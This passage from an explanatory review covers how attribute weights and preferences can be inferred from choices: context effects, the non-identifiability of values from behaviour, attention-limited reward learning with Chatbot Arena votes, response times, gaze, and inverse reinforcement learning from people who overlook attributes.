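Bushong and colleagues add the condition that w(Δ) × Δ must rise with the range, so that a larger advantage never counts for less in total than a smaller one. When a survey question offers two options that differ on two attributes, each attribute's range is the difference between the options. Under focusing, relative thinking or fixed weights, the person then chooses the option that is better on the attribute with the larger undistorted difference. Such questions therefore give the correct exchange rate if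 either range theory is right, but the wine example shows that this is not so under salience theory.

### Laboratory tests

The wine example also distinguishes the theories. The two wines differ by $10 and by 10 points of quality in both the shop and the restaurant, so theories based on range predict indifference in both places. To test the range theories against each other, a researcher has to widen a range instead, while keeping the averages constant.

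In *Range-Dependent Attribute Weighting in Consumer Choice*, Somerville (2022) varied the prices of high- and low-quality versions of several products in a laboratory. Price increases that widened the range led participants to buy more, as relative thinking predicts. Adding a seemingly irrelevant option raised the average participant's willingness to pay by about 17%. A similar change in the job example would raise the exchange rate from $120 to about $140.

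Bushong and colleagues asked online workers to rank four contracts, each offering a payment for a number of tasks. The two middle contracts were the same for everyone, and one offered more money for more work than the other. The best and worst contracts created either a wide range of pay or a wide range of workloads. *Range Effects in Economic Choice* (Bondi, Csaba and colleagues, 2025) reports that the share of workers who preferred the middle contract with less work differed by 10.8 percentage points between the two conditions, in the direction that relative thinking predicts.

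Bondi and colleagues then repeated the experiment with about 400 people in each condition. The two middle contracts paid £2.20 for 9 counting tasks and £2.70 for 12. In the condition with a wide range of pay, the other contracts paid £4.80 for 9 tasks and £0.10 for 12. In the condition with a wide range of work, they paid £2.70 for 1 task and £2.20 for 20. One participant in ten had to carry out the higher-ranked of two randomly drawn contracts, so everyone had a reason to rank them honestly. Other participants ranked contracts that also included translating numbers into letters and waiting at a screen for some minutes. Another group ranked the simple contracts with a bonus for finishing within 30 seconds.

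| Version | Chose less work, wide range of work | Chose less work, wide range of pay | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two attributes | 48.1% | 47.3% | 0.9 points |
| Four attributes | 43.4% | 30.5% | 12.9 points |
| Two attributes, time pressure | 59.1% | 49.6% | 9.5 points |

A positive difference supports focusing, since it means people cared more about work when workloads varied more. With four attributes, the effect is large enough to move the exchange rate in the job example by about $28 per minute, more than the attraction effect that Hasan and colleagues measured. It also counts against salience theory's formula, which predicts no difference because the average pay and workload were the same in both conditions. The evidence about time pressure is weaker because, although the 9.5-point effect was statistically significant, the increase from 0.9 points was only marginally so.

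People may have responded to the ranges even though the result for two attributes was near zero. Each person saw only one condition, so the effects of equal numbers of focusers and relative thinkers would cancel out. It is also unclear why Bushong and colleagues found the opposite effect with such a similar design. Their participants were quicker, with a median of 19 seconds against 35, but this is unlikely to explain the difference, because time pressure moved people towards focusing.

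Bondi and colleagues suggest that focusing and relative thinking both operate. People first decide which attributes to attend to, favouring those with wide ranges, especially when there are many attributes. They then judge differences on those attributes relative to the range. This account fits the evidence reasonably well, but it was partly designed to do so. The safest course for an analyst is to estimate the direction of the effect, for example by setting w(Δ) = Δ^ρ and letting ρ differ between short and long lists of attributes. A positive ρ means focusing, and a ρ between −1 and 0 means relative thinking.

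Range may also be the wrong thing to measure, since Huber and colleagues' moderate and extreme decoys had equal effects. In *A Test of Attribute Normalization vis a Double Decoy Effect*, Daviet and Webb (2019) added a second decoy whose attribute levels lay inside the existing range. If only the range mattered, this should not have changed the relative popularity of the other options, but it significantly reduced the target's relative popularity. *Pairwise Attribute Normalization* (2019) instead compares options two at a time, scoring a level a against a rival's level b as a/(a + b), so every option in the set can matter, including those in the middle.

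### Weights that change during a decision

Evidence-accumulation models, such as the decision field theory that Busemeyer and Townsend published in 1993, describe how a person reaches a choice over time. Her attention moves back and forth between attributes. At each moment she compares the options on the attribute she is attending to, and adds the result to a running total for each option:

total for i at t + 1 = total for i at t + advantage of i on the current attribute + noise

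The person chooses the first option whose total evidence reaches a threshold, or the option with the highest total when time runs out. In fuller versions of the model, early evidence fades and options suppress each other, more strongly if they are similar.

An attribute's effective weight is its importance multiplied by the share of time she attends to it. With the earlier job weights, A's salary advantage is worth 2 units and B's commuting advantage 2.4. If she divides her attention equally, the totals drift towards B and her exchange rate is $120 per minute. If salary takes 60% of her attention, they drift towards A and the rate falls to $80. An analyst who sees only her choices cannot tell whether she cares more about salary or thought about it for longer.

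These models also predict how long decisions take and how choices change with a deadline. The multi-option versions predict that attraction and compromise effects grow as people deliberate, as most of the studies in Spektor and colleagues' review found. The models are a good choice when the analyst has recorded response times or wants to predict choices under time pressure. Otherwise their extra parameters are hard to estimate, and the analyst may have to simulate thousands of decisions to calculate one choice probability.

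### Learning context effects from data

All of these theories specify in advance what changes the weights. Seshadri, Peysakhovich and Ugander (2019), in *Discovering Context Effects from Raw Choice Data*, instead estimate the effect of every option on every other. In their context-dependent version of the logit rule, the utility of option x in the set C is

V(x in C) = sum of u(x, z) over every other option z in C

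Here u(x, z) measures how much z's presence helps or hurts x. Adding a decoy D to a choice between jobs A and B changes the log-odds of B over A by u(B, D) − u(A, D). An ordinary logit is the special case in which D affects A and B equally.

A list of n options requires n(n − 1) − 1 separate numbers, which is 379 for 20 jobs. To reduce this, Seshadri and colleagues give each option two short lists of numbers, a target vector t and a context vector c, and set u(x, z) to the product of c for z and t for x. The utility of x then becomes

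V(x in C) = (sum of the other options' context vectors) · t for x

This model has the same form as an additive value function. The target vector represents the option's attributes, and the other options together set the weights. Tversky and Simonson proposed weights of this kind in 1993 but left researchers to specify them by hand. But the learned attributes need not correspond to salary or minutes, so their weights do not give an exchange rate in dollars.

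The survey also has to vary the number of options per question. If every question offers three options, different values of u fit the answers equally well, however many people respond. Asking about all the pairs and triples from a list of four or more options is enough to single out one value of u.

Seshadri and colleagues applied the model to 5,029 commuting choices and 3,157 shopping trips in the San Francisco Bay Area. They strongly rejected independence of irrelevant alternatives, and their model predicted a held-out fifth of the data better than either an ordinary or a mixed logit. As with the red and blue buses, these results do not prove that the available options changed anyone's weights, because people with different options may also have different tastes. For example, someone may have chosen not to own a car because she dislikes driving, and the model would attribute her taste to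 the absence of a car from her options.

*DeepHalo* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the table of effects with a neural network. Because the network takes each option's attributes as inputs, it can make predictions about new options. It divides utility into an option's own value, the effects of single rivals, the joint effects of pairs of rivals, and so on, up to a group size the analyst sets. On the San Francisco shopping data, a version that stopped at pairs fitted almost as well as the full one. Choices reveal only relative effects, so the analyst can learn that a decoy helped B compared with A, but not whether it made B more attractive or A less attractive.

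Zhang and colleagues compared DeepHalo with other models on 81,086 journeys in London. In the test data, the geometric mean of the probabilities that each model gave to the options people chose was about 42% for an ordinary logit, about 51% for RUMnet, a neural model without context effects, and 53% for DeepHalo. Most of the improvement over the logit therefore came from describing travellers and journeys more flexibly, and only about two points could come from context effects. An analyst who compared DeepHalo only with the ordinary logit would greatly overestimate how much context matters.

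### Attention to attributes

Basu Mallik, Bhattacharya and Bhowmik (2026), in *Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes*, take a more theoretical approach. They ask which patterns of choice would prove that a person follows a particular attention rule. In their additive rule, each attribute has an attention level γ between 0 and 1. An option scores one point on an attribute for every option it is at least as good as, including itself. Its probability of being chosen from n options with m attributes is

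P(x) = 2 / [n(n + 1)m] × sum over attributes of (γ × points of x)

and the person chooses nothing with whatever probability is left over. Suppose γ is 0.6 for salary and 0.9 for commuting time. She then chooses B 40% of the time, A 35%, and neither 25%. If a third employer offers $48,000 with a 70-minute commute, which is worse than A on both attributes, A gets 30% and B only 27.5%. The decoy has reversed their order, although the attention levels stayed the same. The rule cannot make a middle option the most popular of three, so it does not explain the compromise effect.

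The multiplicative rule gives an option special credit only for attributes on which it ranks first. Under this rule, a person often chooses nothing when different options lead on different attributes. With fixed attributes, the rule produces neither the attraction effect nor the compromise effect.

Basu Mallik and colleagues prove that choice data uniquely determine the attention levels and the ranking of options on each attribute under both rules. The data must include choices in which only one attribute is relevant, such as choices from a list of jobs that shows only salaries. The result is of limited help with exchange rates because both rules use only ranks, so a salary advantage of $4,000 counts for no more than one of $400. The additive rule also gives the decoy 17.5% of choices in the example above, but hardly anyone in Huber and colleagues' experiments chose a decoy.

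### Exchange rates or predictions

These models answer different questions, and a model that predicts choices well may not provide an exchange rate at all.

| Model | What the analyst estimates | Undistorted exchange rate |
|---|---|---|
| Lexicographic rule, elimination by aspects | The order of attributes, or the weights of features | No |
| Salience theory | Undistorted weights and δ | Yes, if the theory is right |
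| Focusing, relative thinking | Undistorted values and the effect of range | Yes, if the theory is right |
| Evidence accumulation | Importance and attention | Only with a separate measure of attention |
| Context-dependent logit, DeepHalo | The effects of options on each other | No |
| Additive and multiplicative attention rules | Attention levels and rankings | No |

A job site that wants to know which of ten listings people will click on needs only predictions. If it has plenty of data on similar lists, DeepHalo or a context-dependent logit is enough. An analyst could also use DeepHalo to calculate an exchange rate between salary and commute for each list, by finding changes in the two that leave the predicted choices the same. This would give the analyst many rates, but no indication of which one was free of distortion.

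An employer who has to set compensation for a longer commute needs a single rate, which requires a model that separates the weights from the distortion. In the wine example, salience theory implies that the shop rate is the true rate multiplied by δ, and the restaurant rate is the true rate divided by δ. Multiplying the two observed rates, $0.50 and $2, cancels δ and gives the square of the true rate. The product is 1, so the true rate is $1 and δ is 0.5. This calculation assumes that salience explains the whole difference between the two rates. If the customer enjoys good wine more with a restaurant meal, part of the difference is a real change in how much she values quality, and $1 is not her true rate in either place.

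### Comparing models on new contexts

The usual test of a model is to fit it to most of the choices and predict the rest. If the analyst holds out choices at random, the test data contain the same kinds of sets as the training data, and a flexible model can do well by memorising what people choose in each kind. To find out whether a model explains how weights shift, he should hold out whole contexts. For example, he could fit each model to choices among jobs paying between $44,000 and $54,000, then test it on lists that also include a job paying $90,000, and on lists where every salary is $20,000 higher. The first test distinguishes focusing from relative thinking. The second distinguishes both from salience theory, provided that an extra dollar is worth about the same to people at either salary level. He should use different respondents for fitting and testing, so that a model can't score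 well just by fitting the habits of particular people.

The comparison should include a logit with fixed weights, a mixed logit, and a flexible model without context effects, since the London data show how easily flexibility can be mistaken for context dependence. The analyst can score each model by the average log probability it gave to the options people chose, but should also check whether it predicts the direction in which choices move between contexts. A model can score well by predicting the easy choices while missing the reversals that matter for the exchange rate.

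If salience theory or a range model predicts choices in the new contexts about as well as DeepHalo does, the analyst has some reason to use the simpler model's undistorted weights. If DeepHalo predicts much better, the simpler model omits something that affects choices, and its exchange rate may be wrong even where its predictions look acceptable.

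## What choices alone cannot determine

Two models can predict a person's choices equally well and still imply different exchange rates. In the running example, the person's choices implied that each daily minute of commuting was worth $120 to her, and her matching answer implied $60. One possible explanation is that a minute is worth $120 to her and filling in a salary doubles the weight she gives to money. Another is that a minute is worth $60 and choosing halves that weight. Both explanations predict the same choices and the same matching answers, so her exchange rate is not identified, meaning that even unlimited data of these two kinds could not show which explanation is right.

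### Any values fit any behaviour

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove that this problem arises in a more general setting. They describe a person by a pair (p, R), where R is her reward function and p is her planner, the procedure (including any biases) that turns what she wants into what she does. Her policy π specifies what she would do in every situation, and a pair fits her behaviour if p(R) = π. They assume that the observer already knows the whole policy, so watching her for longer would add no information.

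Any reward function can be paired with a planner that produces the policy π, because a planner could output π whatever the reward function is. An analyst could therefore claim that the person in the job example loves commuting, hates money, and picks jobs by a fixed habit unrelated to either preference.

The natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair. They then construct three absurd pairs directly from the policy:

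| Reward function | Planner | What the pair implies |
|---|---|---|
| Zero for everything | Outputs π regardless of reward | She wants nothing and acts from habit |
| 1 for the action π prescribes, 0 for any other | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | She is perfectly rational and wants only to do what she does |
| −1 for the action π prescribes, 0 for any other | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | She hates what she does and always does the worst thing |

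Suppose the correct pair takes a program of 10,000 characters. Running its planner on its reward function produces the policy, and perhaps 100 more characters are enough to turn that policy into any absurd pair. Each absurd pair therefore needs at most about 10,100 characters, and far fewer if there is a shorter way to produce the policy, so we cannot clearly rule out any of them by preferring short programs.

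The same trick also works on the correct pair. If we define the reversed planner −p by (−p)(R) = p(−R), then (−p)(−R) = p(R) = π, so a person with the opposite values and a reversed planner would behave identically. The two programs have almost the same length, and the choice of programming language could make either one slightly shorter than the other.

In a poker example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice has a very strong hand and calls Bob's confident bet. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have inferred from his confidence that he holds the better hand. Her call fits both goals, even though they are exact opposites. Watching her play when she knows Bob's cards would help, but only if we assume that she wants the same thing in both games.

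### Assumptions that restore inference

The three absurd pairs matter more if the correct pair is more complex than they are, which Armstrong and Mindermann argue but present as a conjecture. A correct pair would have to specify, for instance, how much an irrelevant number raises the price someone will pay for chocolate, and why the effect seems weaker for wine. *Preferences and biases, the information argument* makes the case more briefly: biases and preferences together contain more information than behaviour does, so they cannot be deduced from behaviour alone.

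This argument has a weakness. The laws of physics also imply things that no experiment has tested, yet they may still be the shortest description of the experiments run so far. If a person's brain combines values with a decision procedure, the correct pair could likewise be the shortest description of her behaviour. Even then, the absurd pairs would be only slightly longer, and the reversed pair would remain a problem.

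The better reply is that inference can start from more than simplicity. People routinely agree about what others want and when those others are making a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann take this as evidence that people share assumptions they did not learn from observation. They call these normative assumptions and hope that, given a minimal set of them, the rest can be inferred from data. *Learning human preferences* (Armstrong, 2020) describes an optimistic scenario in which labelling a few examples of biases might be enough.

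Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, describe some candidate assumptions. They first assume that a person plans in the same way in similar tasks. This does not rule out the reversed pair, since someone could pursue the opposite of her values in every task. They therefore also assume either that she comes close to achieving what she wants, or that the analyst already knows what she wants in some of the tasks. Their algorithms for learning biases from behaviour are based on these assumptions.

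An analyst studying job choices can rule out the three absurd pairs and the reversed pair by assuming that the person's values depend only on the salary and commute of the job she gets, and that she likes higher pay and shorter commutes. Hardly anyone would dispute these assumptions, but they leave both the $60 and $120 accounts possible. To choose between those two, the analyst has to assume something about which task distorts the person's weights, and that is much easier to dispute.

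### Close options and hidden differences

Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, studies a more specific problem, which arises when people do not notice everything that matters to them. In Xing's model, the log-odds of choosing option i over option j are

ℓᵢⱼ = ηᵢⱼ + βᵢⱼ (Rᵢ − Rⱼ)

Here R is the value the person would give an option after considering everything relevant. The attention multiplier β, which is never negative, measures how strongly the difference in value affects the choice. The default η covers everything that favours one option regardless of value, such as its position on the page. The formula is motivated by the theory of rational inattention, in which people acquire only as much information as is worth the effort.

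A nearly even vote can mean that two options are close in value, or that they differ a lot but people barely attend to the difference. If the options differ in value by 0.2 and people attend fully (β = 1), the better one gets 55% of the votes. It also gets 55% if the options differ by 2 but β is only 0.1. The first case could be two similar employment contracts, and the second could be two contracts, one of which has a clause in small print that lets the employer cut pay. A Bradley–Terry model treats both cases as small differences in value. Xing is mainly concerned with language models, whose answers can be fluent but subtly misleading.

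Uneven attention can reverse a ranking. Suppose people compare three chatbot answers, A, B and C, with values 2, 1 and 0. There are no defaults, and ε is a small number such as 0.1.

| Pair | Difference in value | Attention | Observed log-odds | Bradley–Terry fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | ε | ε | −2ε/3 |
| A over C | 2 | ε/2 | ε | 8ε/3 |
| B over C | 1 | 5ε | 5ε | 10ε/3 |

The majority favours the better answer in every pair. The Bradley–Terry model has to explain all three results with one score per answer. Set C's score to zero and call the other two a and b. When the log-odds are small and each pair gets equally many votes, maximum likelihood approximately minimises

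(a − b − ε)² + (a − ε)² + (b − 5ε)²

Setting the derivatives to zero gives 2a − b = 2ε and 2b − a = 4ε, so a = 8ε/3 and b = 10ε/3. The model ranks B above A, although A is better and wins their direct comparison. B gets its high score because its superiority to C is easy to see.

More votes in the same proportions would only make the analyst more confident in the wrong ranking. Changing the proportions can correct the ranking. By the same approximation, A comes first if people compare A with B more than twice as often as they compare each of the other pairs. The ranking therefore depends partly on how often each pair is compared.

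### The cycle test

Xing shows that a set of scores can fit the votes exactly if and only if the log-odds add up to zero around every cycle of comparisons. With scores a, b and c, the log-odds of A over B, B over C and C over A are a − b, b − c and c − a, which add up to zero. In the example they add up to ε + 5ε − ε = 5ε, so no scores can fit exactly. The best fit spreads this discrepancy evenly, missing each pair's log-odds by 5ε/3. Equal attention across pairs meets the condition because it multiplies every difference in value by the same number.

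Scores can pass the test and still differ from values. Suppose voters give a bonus to longer answers. The default for a pair is then the difference between the two answers' bonuses, and these differences also sum to zero around every cycle. The model would fit perfectly, but each score would be the answer's value plus its bonus.

Xing also proves that votes alone cannot separate value, attention and defaults. An analyst can pick any values and any attention multipliers he likes, then set each default to

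ηᵢⱼ = ℓᵢⱼ − βᵢⱼ (Rᵢ − Rⱼ)

and the model reproduces the votes exactly. If he rules out defaults but lets attention vary freely, any values that agree with the majorities will fit. In the job example he would be back to bounds. A majority for B over A would still imply that a daily minute is worth at least $100, but the size of the majority would add nothing.

Uneven attention can distort an exchange rate less than it distorts a ranking from Bradley–Terry scores. Without defaults, the log-odds are zero exactly when the options are equally good, as long as people pay some attention. The salary at which the person is equally likely to take either job is therefore still $45,200, which gives the correct $120 per minute. A default moves this point. If the 20-minute job is listed first and gains 0.2 in log-odds from its position, the estimate rises to $130 with full attention and $140 with half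 attention. The estimate also changes if people notice salaries more readily than commuting times, because attention then alters the weights.

### Cycles in Chatbot Arena votes

Xing applied the cycle test to votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous language models. Excluding ties and pairs of models with fewer than 100 decisive votes left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs. About 4.2% of the variation in log-odds was cyclic, meaning that no set of scores could reproduce it. In 2,000 simulations where a Bradley–Terry model was exactly right, chance alone produced about 2.5%, and a share as high as 4.2% was rare (p = 0.008).

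This is reasonable evidence that one score per model cannot fully describe the votes, but the misfit is small. In the example with A, B and C, the cyclic share is 31%. Reversals in the Arena probably occur only between models with similar scores. The evidence is weaker (p = 0.06) if ties count as half a win for each side.

It is less clear that attention is the cause. The votes come from many people asking different questions, and pooling people with different tastes can create cycles even if everyone is fully attentive. The excess was largest for coding questions, where faults may be hard to spot, but there was none for mathematics, where faults might be just as hard to spot. The samples for individual subjects were too small to show whether attention was the cause.

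### Repeated tradeoffs and known answers

An analyst can learn more by presenting the same two options in several ways. Suppose the log-odds of choosing the 20-minute job are 0.6 when it is listed first and 0.2 when it is listed second. If position helps each job equally, being listed first shifts the log-odds by 0.2 in a job's favor, and the average of 0.4 reflects the difference in value. If the average rises to 0.8 when the same jobs appear in a clearer table, attention has doubled, assuming the table did not change what people wanted. The analyst still would not know whether people noticed everything relevant in the clearer table.

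Restrictions on attention help for the same reason. If the multiplier depends only on the question's format, and not on which jobs appear in it, the analyst can estimate each format's multiplier relative to the others. The analyst can then test the restriction by checking whether a new format multiplies the log-odds for every pair of jobs by the same factor.

Questions with known answers can show how strongly a real difference between options affects a person's choices. Xing reanalysed an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 judgements about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. For each additional step of difference between the bars, the log-odds of a correct answer rose by 0.45 for one participant and 2.70 for another. With a one-step difference, the first would be right about 61% of the time and the second about 94%. An analyst who did not know the angles might have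 concluded that the first participant considered the bars almost equally good.

A job survey could test attention by asking which of two pay packages is worth more in total. But someone who is careful with arithmetic may still overlook a commute, so the analyst has to assume that people are as attentive when choosing between jobs as when comparing pay. Shah and colleagues make a similar assumption when they learn a person's planner from tasks with known rewards, though they acknowledge that people probably have different biases in different tasks.

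### Response times

People usually take longer to choose between options they value almost equally. Konovalov and Krajbich (2019), in *Revealed strength of preference*, tested whether this pattern is reliable enough to reveal preferences. Participants chose between safe and risky amounts of money, between $25 now and more later, or between ways of dividing money with a stranger. In all three tasks, participants responded most slowly near the point where their other choices implied indifference.

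In one experiment, 61 people first chose whether to accept an even chance of winning $12 or losing $7.50. Forty-four made the same choice, to decline, but those who declined faster tended to be more averse to losses in the experiment as a whole (a correlation of 0.43).

Konovalov and Krajbich then tried to recover preferences without using the choices. They took the slowest 10% of each person's decisions, calculated what preference would make the person indifferent in each, and averaged the results. These estimates correlated with estimates from choices at between 0.44 and 0.71. The correlation was highest for choices between money now and money later, which reveal an exchange rate between money and delay. Chabris, Laibson, Morris and colleagues, in *Measuring intertemporal preferences using response times*, also compared the two methods for such choices and found nearly identical discount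 rates.

Slow choices were also less stable. When people faced the same risky choice twice, their median time on the first choice was 2.36 seconds if they later reversed it and 1.4 seconds if they repeated it. In the job example, an analyst might therefore give less weight to a slow choice or ask the question again.

Response times can also replace an assumption about noise. Suppose B's advantage over A is 1 on 60% of days and −2 on the other 40%. The person chooses B more often, although A is better on average. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2018), in *Time Will Tell*, point out that without assumptions about the noise, choices reveal nothing about preferences. If larger differences lead to faster choices, however, her choices of A in this example will be suspiciously quick. They prove that someone who chooses B with probability p above one half must value B at least as much as A if

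F_A(t) ≤ [p / (1 − p)] × F_B(t) at every time t

where F_A(t) is the share of her A choices that she makes within time t, and F_B(t) is the same for B. If she chooses B 60% of the time, the factor is 1.5. When she has made 30% of her B choices within two seconds, she may have made at most 45% of her A choices by then. If the condition fails, the analyst cannot conclude that she prefers B.

A similar problem arises when an analyst pools answers from anonymous people. Suppose 60% of workers slightly prefer B, by a difference in value of 1, and 40% strongly prefer A, by a difference of 3. On average, workers value A more by 0.6. But each choice counts once, however strong the preference behind it, and under a typical level of noise B gets about 53% of the choices.

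Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) prove in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that response times make it possible to recover people's average preference, even if each person answers only once. They use a drift-diffusion model, in which a person choosing between two options accumulates evidence until it reaches a decision threshold. The log-odds of choosing one option over the other equal 2 × decision threshold × difference in value. Choices alone therefore cannot distinguish a high threshold from a large difference in value, but response times can, because a high threshold makes people slower and a large difference makes them faster.

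The proof assumes that everyone has the same threshold. If some people are more cautious, the method will underestimate the strength of their preferences because they choose slowly. Echenique and colleagues tested the method on 13,793 choices that 98 people made between a smaller payment today and a larger one later. They compared the estimated weights with the average of weights fitted to each person separately, on a measure where 1 means identical proportions. The method reached 0.998 with 5,000 choices, while the estimate from choices alone stopped improving at about 0.994. The choice-only estimate was therefore biased, but only slightly in this case.

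Response times are less useful for finding hidden differences. In the experiment with tilted bars, average response times fell from 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally good to 1.4 seconds when they differed most. Xing takes this as evidence that timing can distinguish a near-tie from a large difference that people fail to resolve, but the difference in this experiment was always visible. Someone who misses a clause in a contract's small print may hesitate just as they would between two equally good contracts, or decide quickly for some other reason. Konovalov and Krajbich also warn that a long response time may reflect careful thought instead of indifference, and most of their evidence comes from decisions that took a few seconds.

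### Gaze

Eye-tracking gives more direct evidence of what people noticed. If someone never looks at the row with commuting times, her choice is weak evidence of how much she minds commuting. In the experiment with bars, each additional second spent looking at one bar instead of the other went with a 0.91 increase in the log-odds of choosing it, for the same actual difference between the bars. That is nearly as much as one step of real improvement, which added 1.14 on average.

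A link between how long people look at an option and whether they choose it does not establish that looking caused the choice, because people may look longer at an option they are already inclined to choose. An analyst could test whether looking affects choice by randomly varying how long each option stays on the screen. Even then, people may look at a clause without understanding it.

### What more answers can cure

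More votes reduce chance error, but the number needed can be very large. Suppose two options differ in value by 0.4, and an analyst wants to identify the better one with at most a 5% chance of error. By Xing's formula, he needs at least about 20 votes if people attend fully, and about 2,000 if the multiplier is 0.1. This assumes that he knows the multiplier and that there is no default. If the multiplier is zero, no number of votes is enough.

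Strong preferences also make choices less informative. If nearly everyone takes the same job, it takes many answers to tell whether the log-odds are 5 or 6. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) shows that, in a linear model, the error of an estimate from choices alone grows exponentially with the size of the true weights, but only linearly when response times are also used. Response times therefore reduce the amount of data needed in this case, though enough choices would eventually give the same answer.

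| Problem | Would more of the same answers cure it? | What else would help |
|---|---|---|
| Few answers | Yes | Options closer to indifference |
| Choices that nearly always go one way | Yes, but slowly | Response times |
| Low attention, known and equal across pairs | Yes, unless it is zero | Making differences easier to see |
| Attention that varies between pairs in unknown ways | No | The same pairs in several formats, questions with known answers |
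| A default towards one position | No | Swapping the positions |
| Anonymous people with preferences of different strength | No | Several answers per person, or response times if thresholds are equal |
| Unknown values and an unknown decision procedure | No | Assumptions about what people want or how they decide |

An analyst can often tell these cases apart by imagining that every percentage in the data is exact. If the exchange rate could then be calculated, the analyst needs a larger sample. If two different rates would still fit, the analyst needs another kind of evidence or an assumption he or she is prepared to defend.

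## Inverse reinforcement learning from people with limited attention

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a person's attribute weights from sequences of actions, such as driving, cooking or carrying a cup of coffee. It relies on an assumed model of how the person decides. In the usual model, the person considers every attribute that matters to them, so if they overlook one, the algorithm gives it no weight even though they care about it.

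### How the standard algorithm finds the weights

The analyst first lists the attributes, which machine learning researchers call features, and adds up each one along a path. For a drive to work, the totals might be the minutes on the road and the number of icy bridges. He then assumes that the reward of a path is a weighted sum of its totals:

R(path) = θ₁φ₁(path) + θ₂φ₂(path) + … + θₖφₖ(path)

Each φ is a total and each θ is a weight. Next, he applies the logit rule with whole paths as the options, so the probability of a path is proportional (∝) to its exponentiated reward:

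P(path) ∝ exp(R(path))

Finally, a program estimates the weights by maximum likelihood. It starts from a guess and compares the average of each attribute in the person's paths with the average the model predicts. If she spends less time on the road than predicted, the program increases the penalty on each minute. It stops when the averages agree.

Suppose a commuter has three routes to work in winter. A minute on the road has a weight of −0.2 and an icy bridge a weight of −1, so she would drive five more minutes to avoid a bridge. The logit rule gives these shares:

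| Route | Minutes | Icy bridges | Share if she notices the ice | Share if she does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 20 | 2 | 35% | 65% |
| Middle | 24 | 1 | 42% | 29% |
| Long | 32 | 0 | 23% | 6% |

If she does not notice the ice, the log-odds are 0.8 for the short route over the middle one and 1.6 for the middle route over the long one. Writing t for the cost of a minute and b for the cost of a bridge, the analyst needs

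4t − b = 0.8 and 8t − b = 1.6

The solution is t = 0.2 and b = 0. The model fits her behaviour perfectly, but it gives bridges zero weight, and a thousand more mornings of data would not change that. A navigation app using these weights would send her over a second icy bridge to save four minutes, although she would accept a five-minute delay to avoid it.

Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, describe the problem by giving each attribute its own attention level β:

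P(path) ∝ exp(β₁θ₁φ₁ + β₂θ₂φ₂ + … + βₖθₖφₖ)

Xing's model of comparisons applied one multiplier to the whole difference in value. Here, as in evidence-accumulation models, attention can differ between attributes, and only the product of β and θ affects behaviour. If the commuter gives ice half as much attention as time, the analyst will infer that avoiding a bridge is worth 2.5 minutes to her. If she gives ice no attention, her choices are consistent with any value of θ for ice.

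### Asking about an overlooked attribute

Merker and colleagues propose that a robot should look for attributes that people may have overlooked and ask about them. In their example, someone guides a robot arm to show it how to carry coffee across a table. She concentrates on keeping the cup upright, and the arm passes a laptop at a different distance each time. Attributes that people control tend to vary little between demonstrations, so a large variation suggests that she either overlooked the laptop or does not mind how close the arm comes to it. The robot compares the variation with that of simulated demonstrators who do and do not control the distance. It then reports that it is uncertain about the distance to the laptop and asks for more demonstrations.

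The algorithm uses the new demonstrations mainly as evidence about the attribute it named, and the old ones mainly as evidence about the other attributes. In simulations, this method recovered the correct reward function faster than asking about attributes at random.

The evidence from people is more mixed. Twelve participants taught a real robot arm, which either asked for demonstrations without guidance, first showed what it had learned, or named the attribute it was unsure about. On a scale where 1 is the full range of possible rewards, naming the attribute improved the learned behaviour by 0.021, while the other two conditions made it slightly worse. But without the special weighting of old and new demonstrations, naming the attribute also made it worse, by 0.017. With the weighting applied in all three conditions, the differences between them were no longer statistically significant.

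Most of the gain therefore seems to come from knowing which attribute a demonstration is about. This is still a reason for the robot to name the attribute, since otherwise it would have to guess what the person was attending to. But the robot always named the correct attribute in this study, so the study did not test whether it can find overlooked attributes in real people's demonstrations.

### Inferring preferences and biases together

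Earlier researchers tried to infer both a person's preferences and her biases from the same behaviour. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, considered false beliefs and hyperbolic discounting, in which a person divides the value of a reward by 1 + kd, where d is the delay and k measures her impatience. If k is 1 per day, she prefers $100 now to $110 tomorrow, which is worth only $55 to her today. But she prefers $110 in 31 days, worth $3.44 to her today, to $100 in 30 days, worth $3.23. She will therefore plan to wait for the $110, then take the $100 when day 30 arrives.

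In one example from Evans and colleagues, Alice sets out for a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop and goes in. Beth has similar preferences but foresees the temptation, so she takes a longer route that avoids the shop. Either path would be hard to explain with an algorithm that allows only for random error. Their program calculates the probability of each of many combinations of preferences, beliefs, impatience and foresight, given the path. It also allows for rival explanations. For example, if a noodle shop on Beth's route is closed, she may have been heading there without knowing it was closed.

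They then gave the program three trips by a fictional diner, who ate doughnuts twice and went to the café once. A model without the bias inferred that the diner preferred doughnuts, while their program gave a 59% probability that the diner preferred the café. Of 50 people who saw the same trips, 54% (±7 points) also thought the diner preferred the café, which is compatible with an even split. Agreement with human judges is also a weak test, because nobody knew what the diner preferred.

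The program could find only the biases its designers had included. Shah and colleagues therefore tried to learn the whole decision procedure from data. They simulated agents moving around small grids with walls and seven squares that carried rewards or penalties. Some agents planned well, while others were short-sighted, impatient, overconfident or too cautious, and each kind also had a noisy version. A neural network learned to imitate how an agent planned in 7,000 tasks with known rewards, and then inferred the rewards in 1,000 others. The researchers scored each method by the share of the maximum reward that an optimal planner would collect using the inferred rewards.

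On average, learning the procedure scored 89.5%, compared with 79.7% when the same kind of network assumed noisy rationality and 67.0% when it assumed perfect planning. But the network planned imprecisely, and an exact planning algorithm that assumed near-perfect behaviour did better than the learned procedure for every agent without noise, including the biased ones. For agents whose only fault was noise, the exact algorithm scored only 8.7%, while the learned procedure scored 91.4%. A version with no known rewards and no initial assumption of good planning scored 2.6%, as expected from the general impossibility result.

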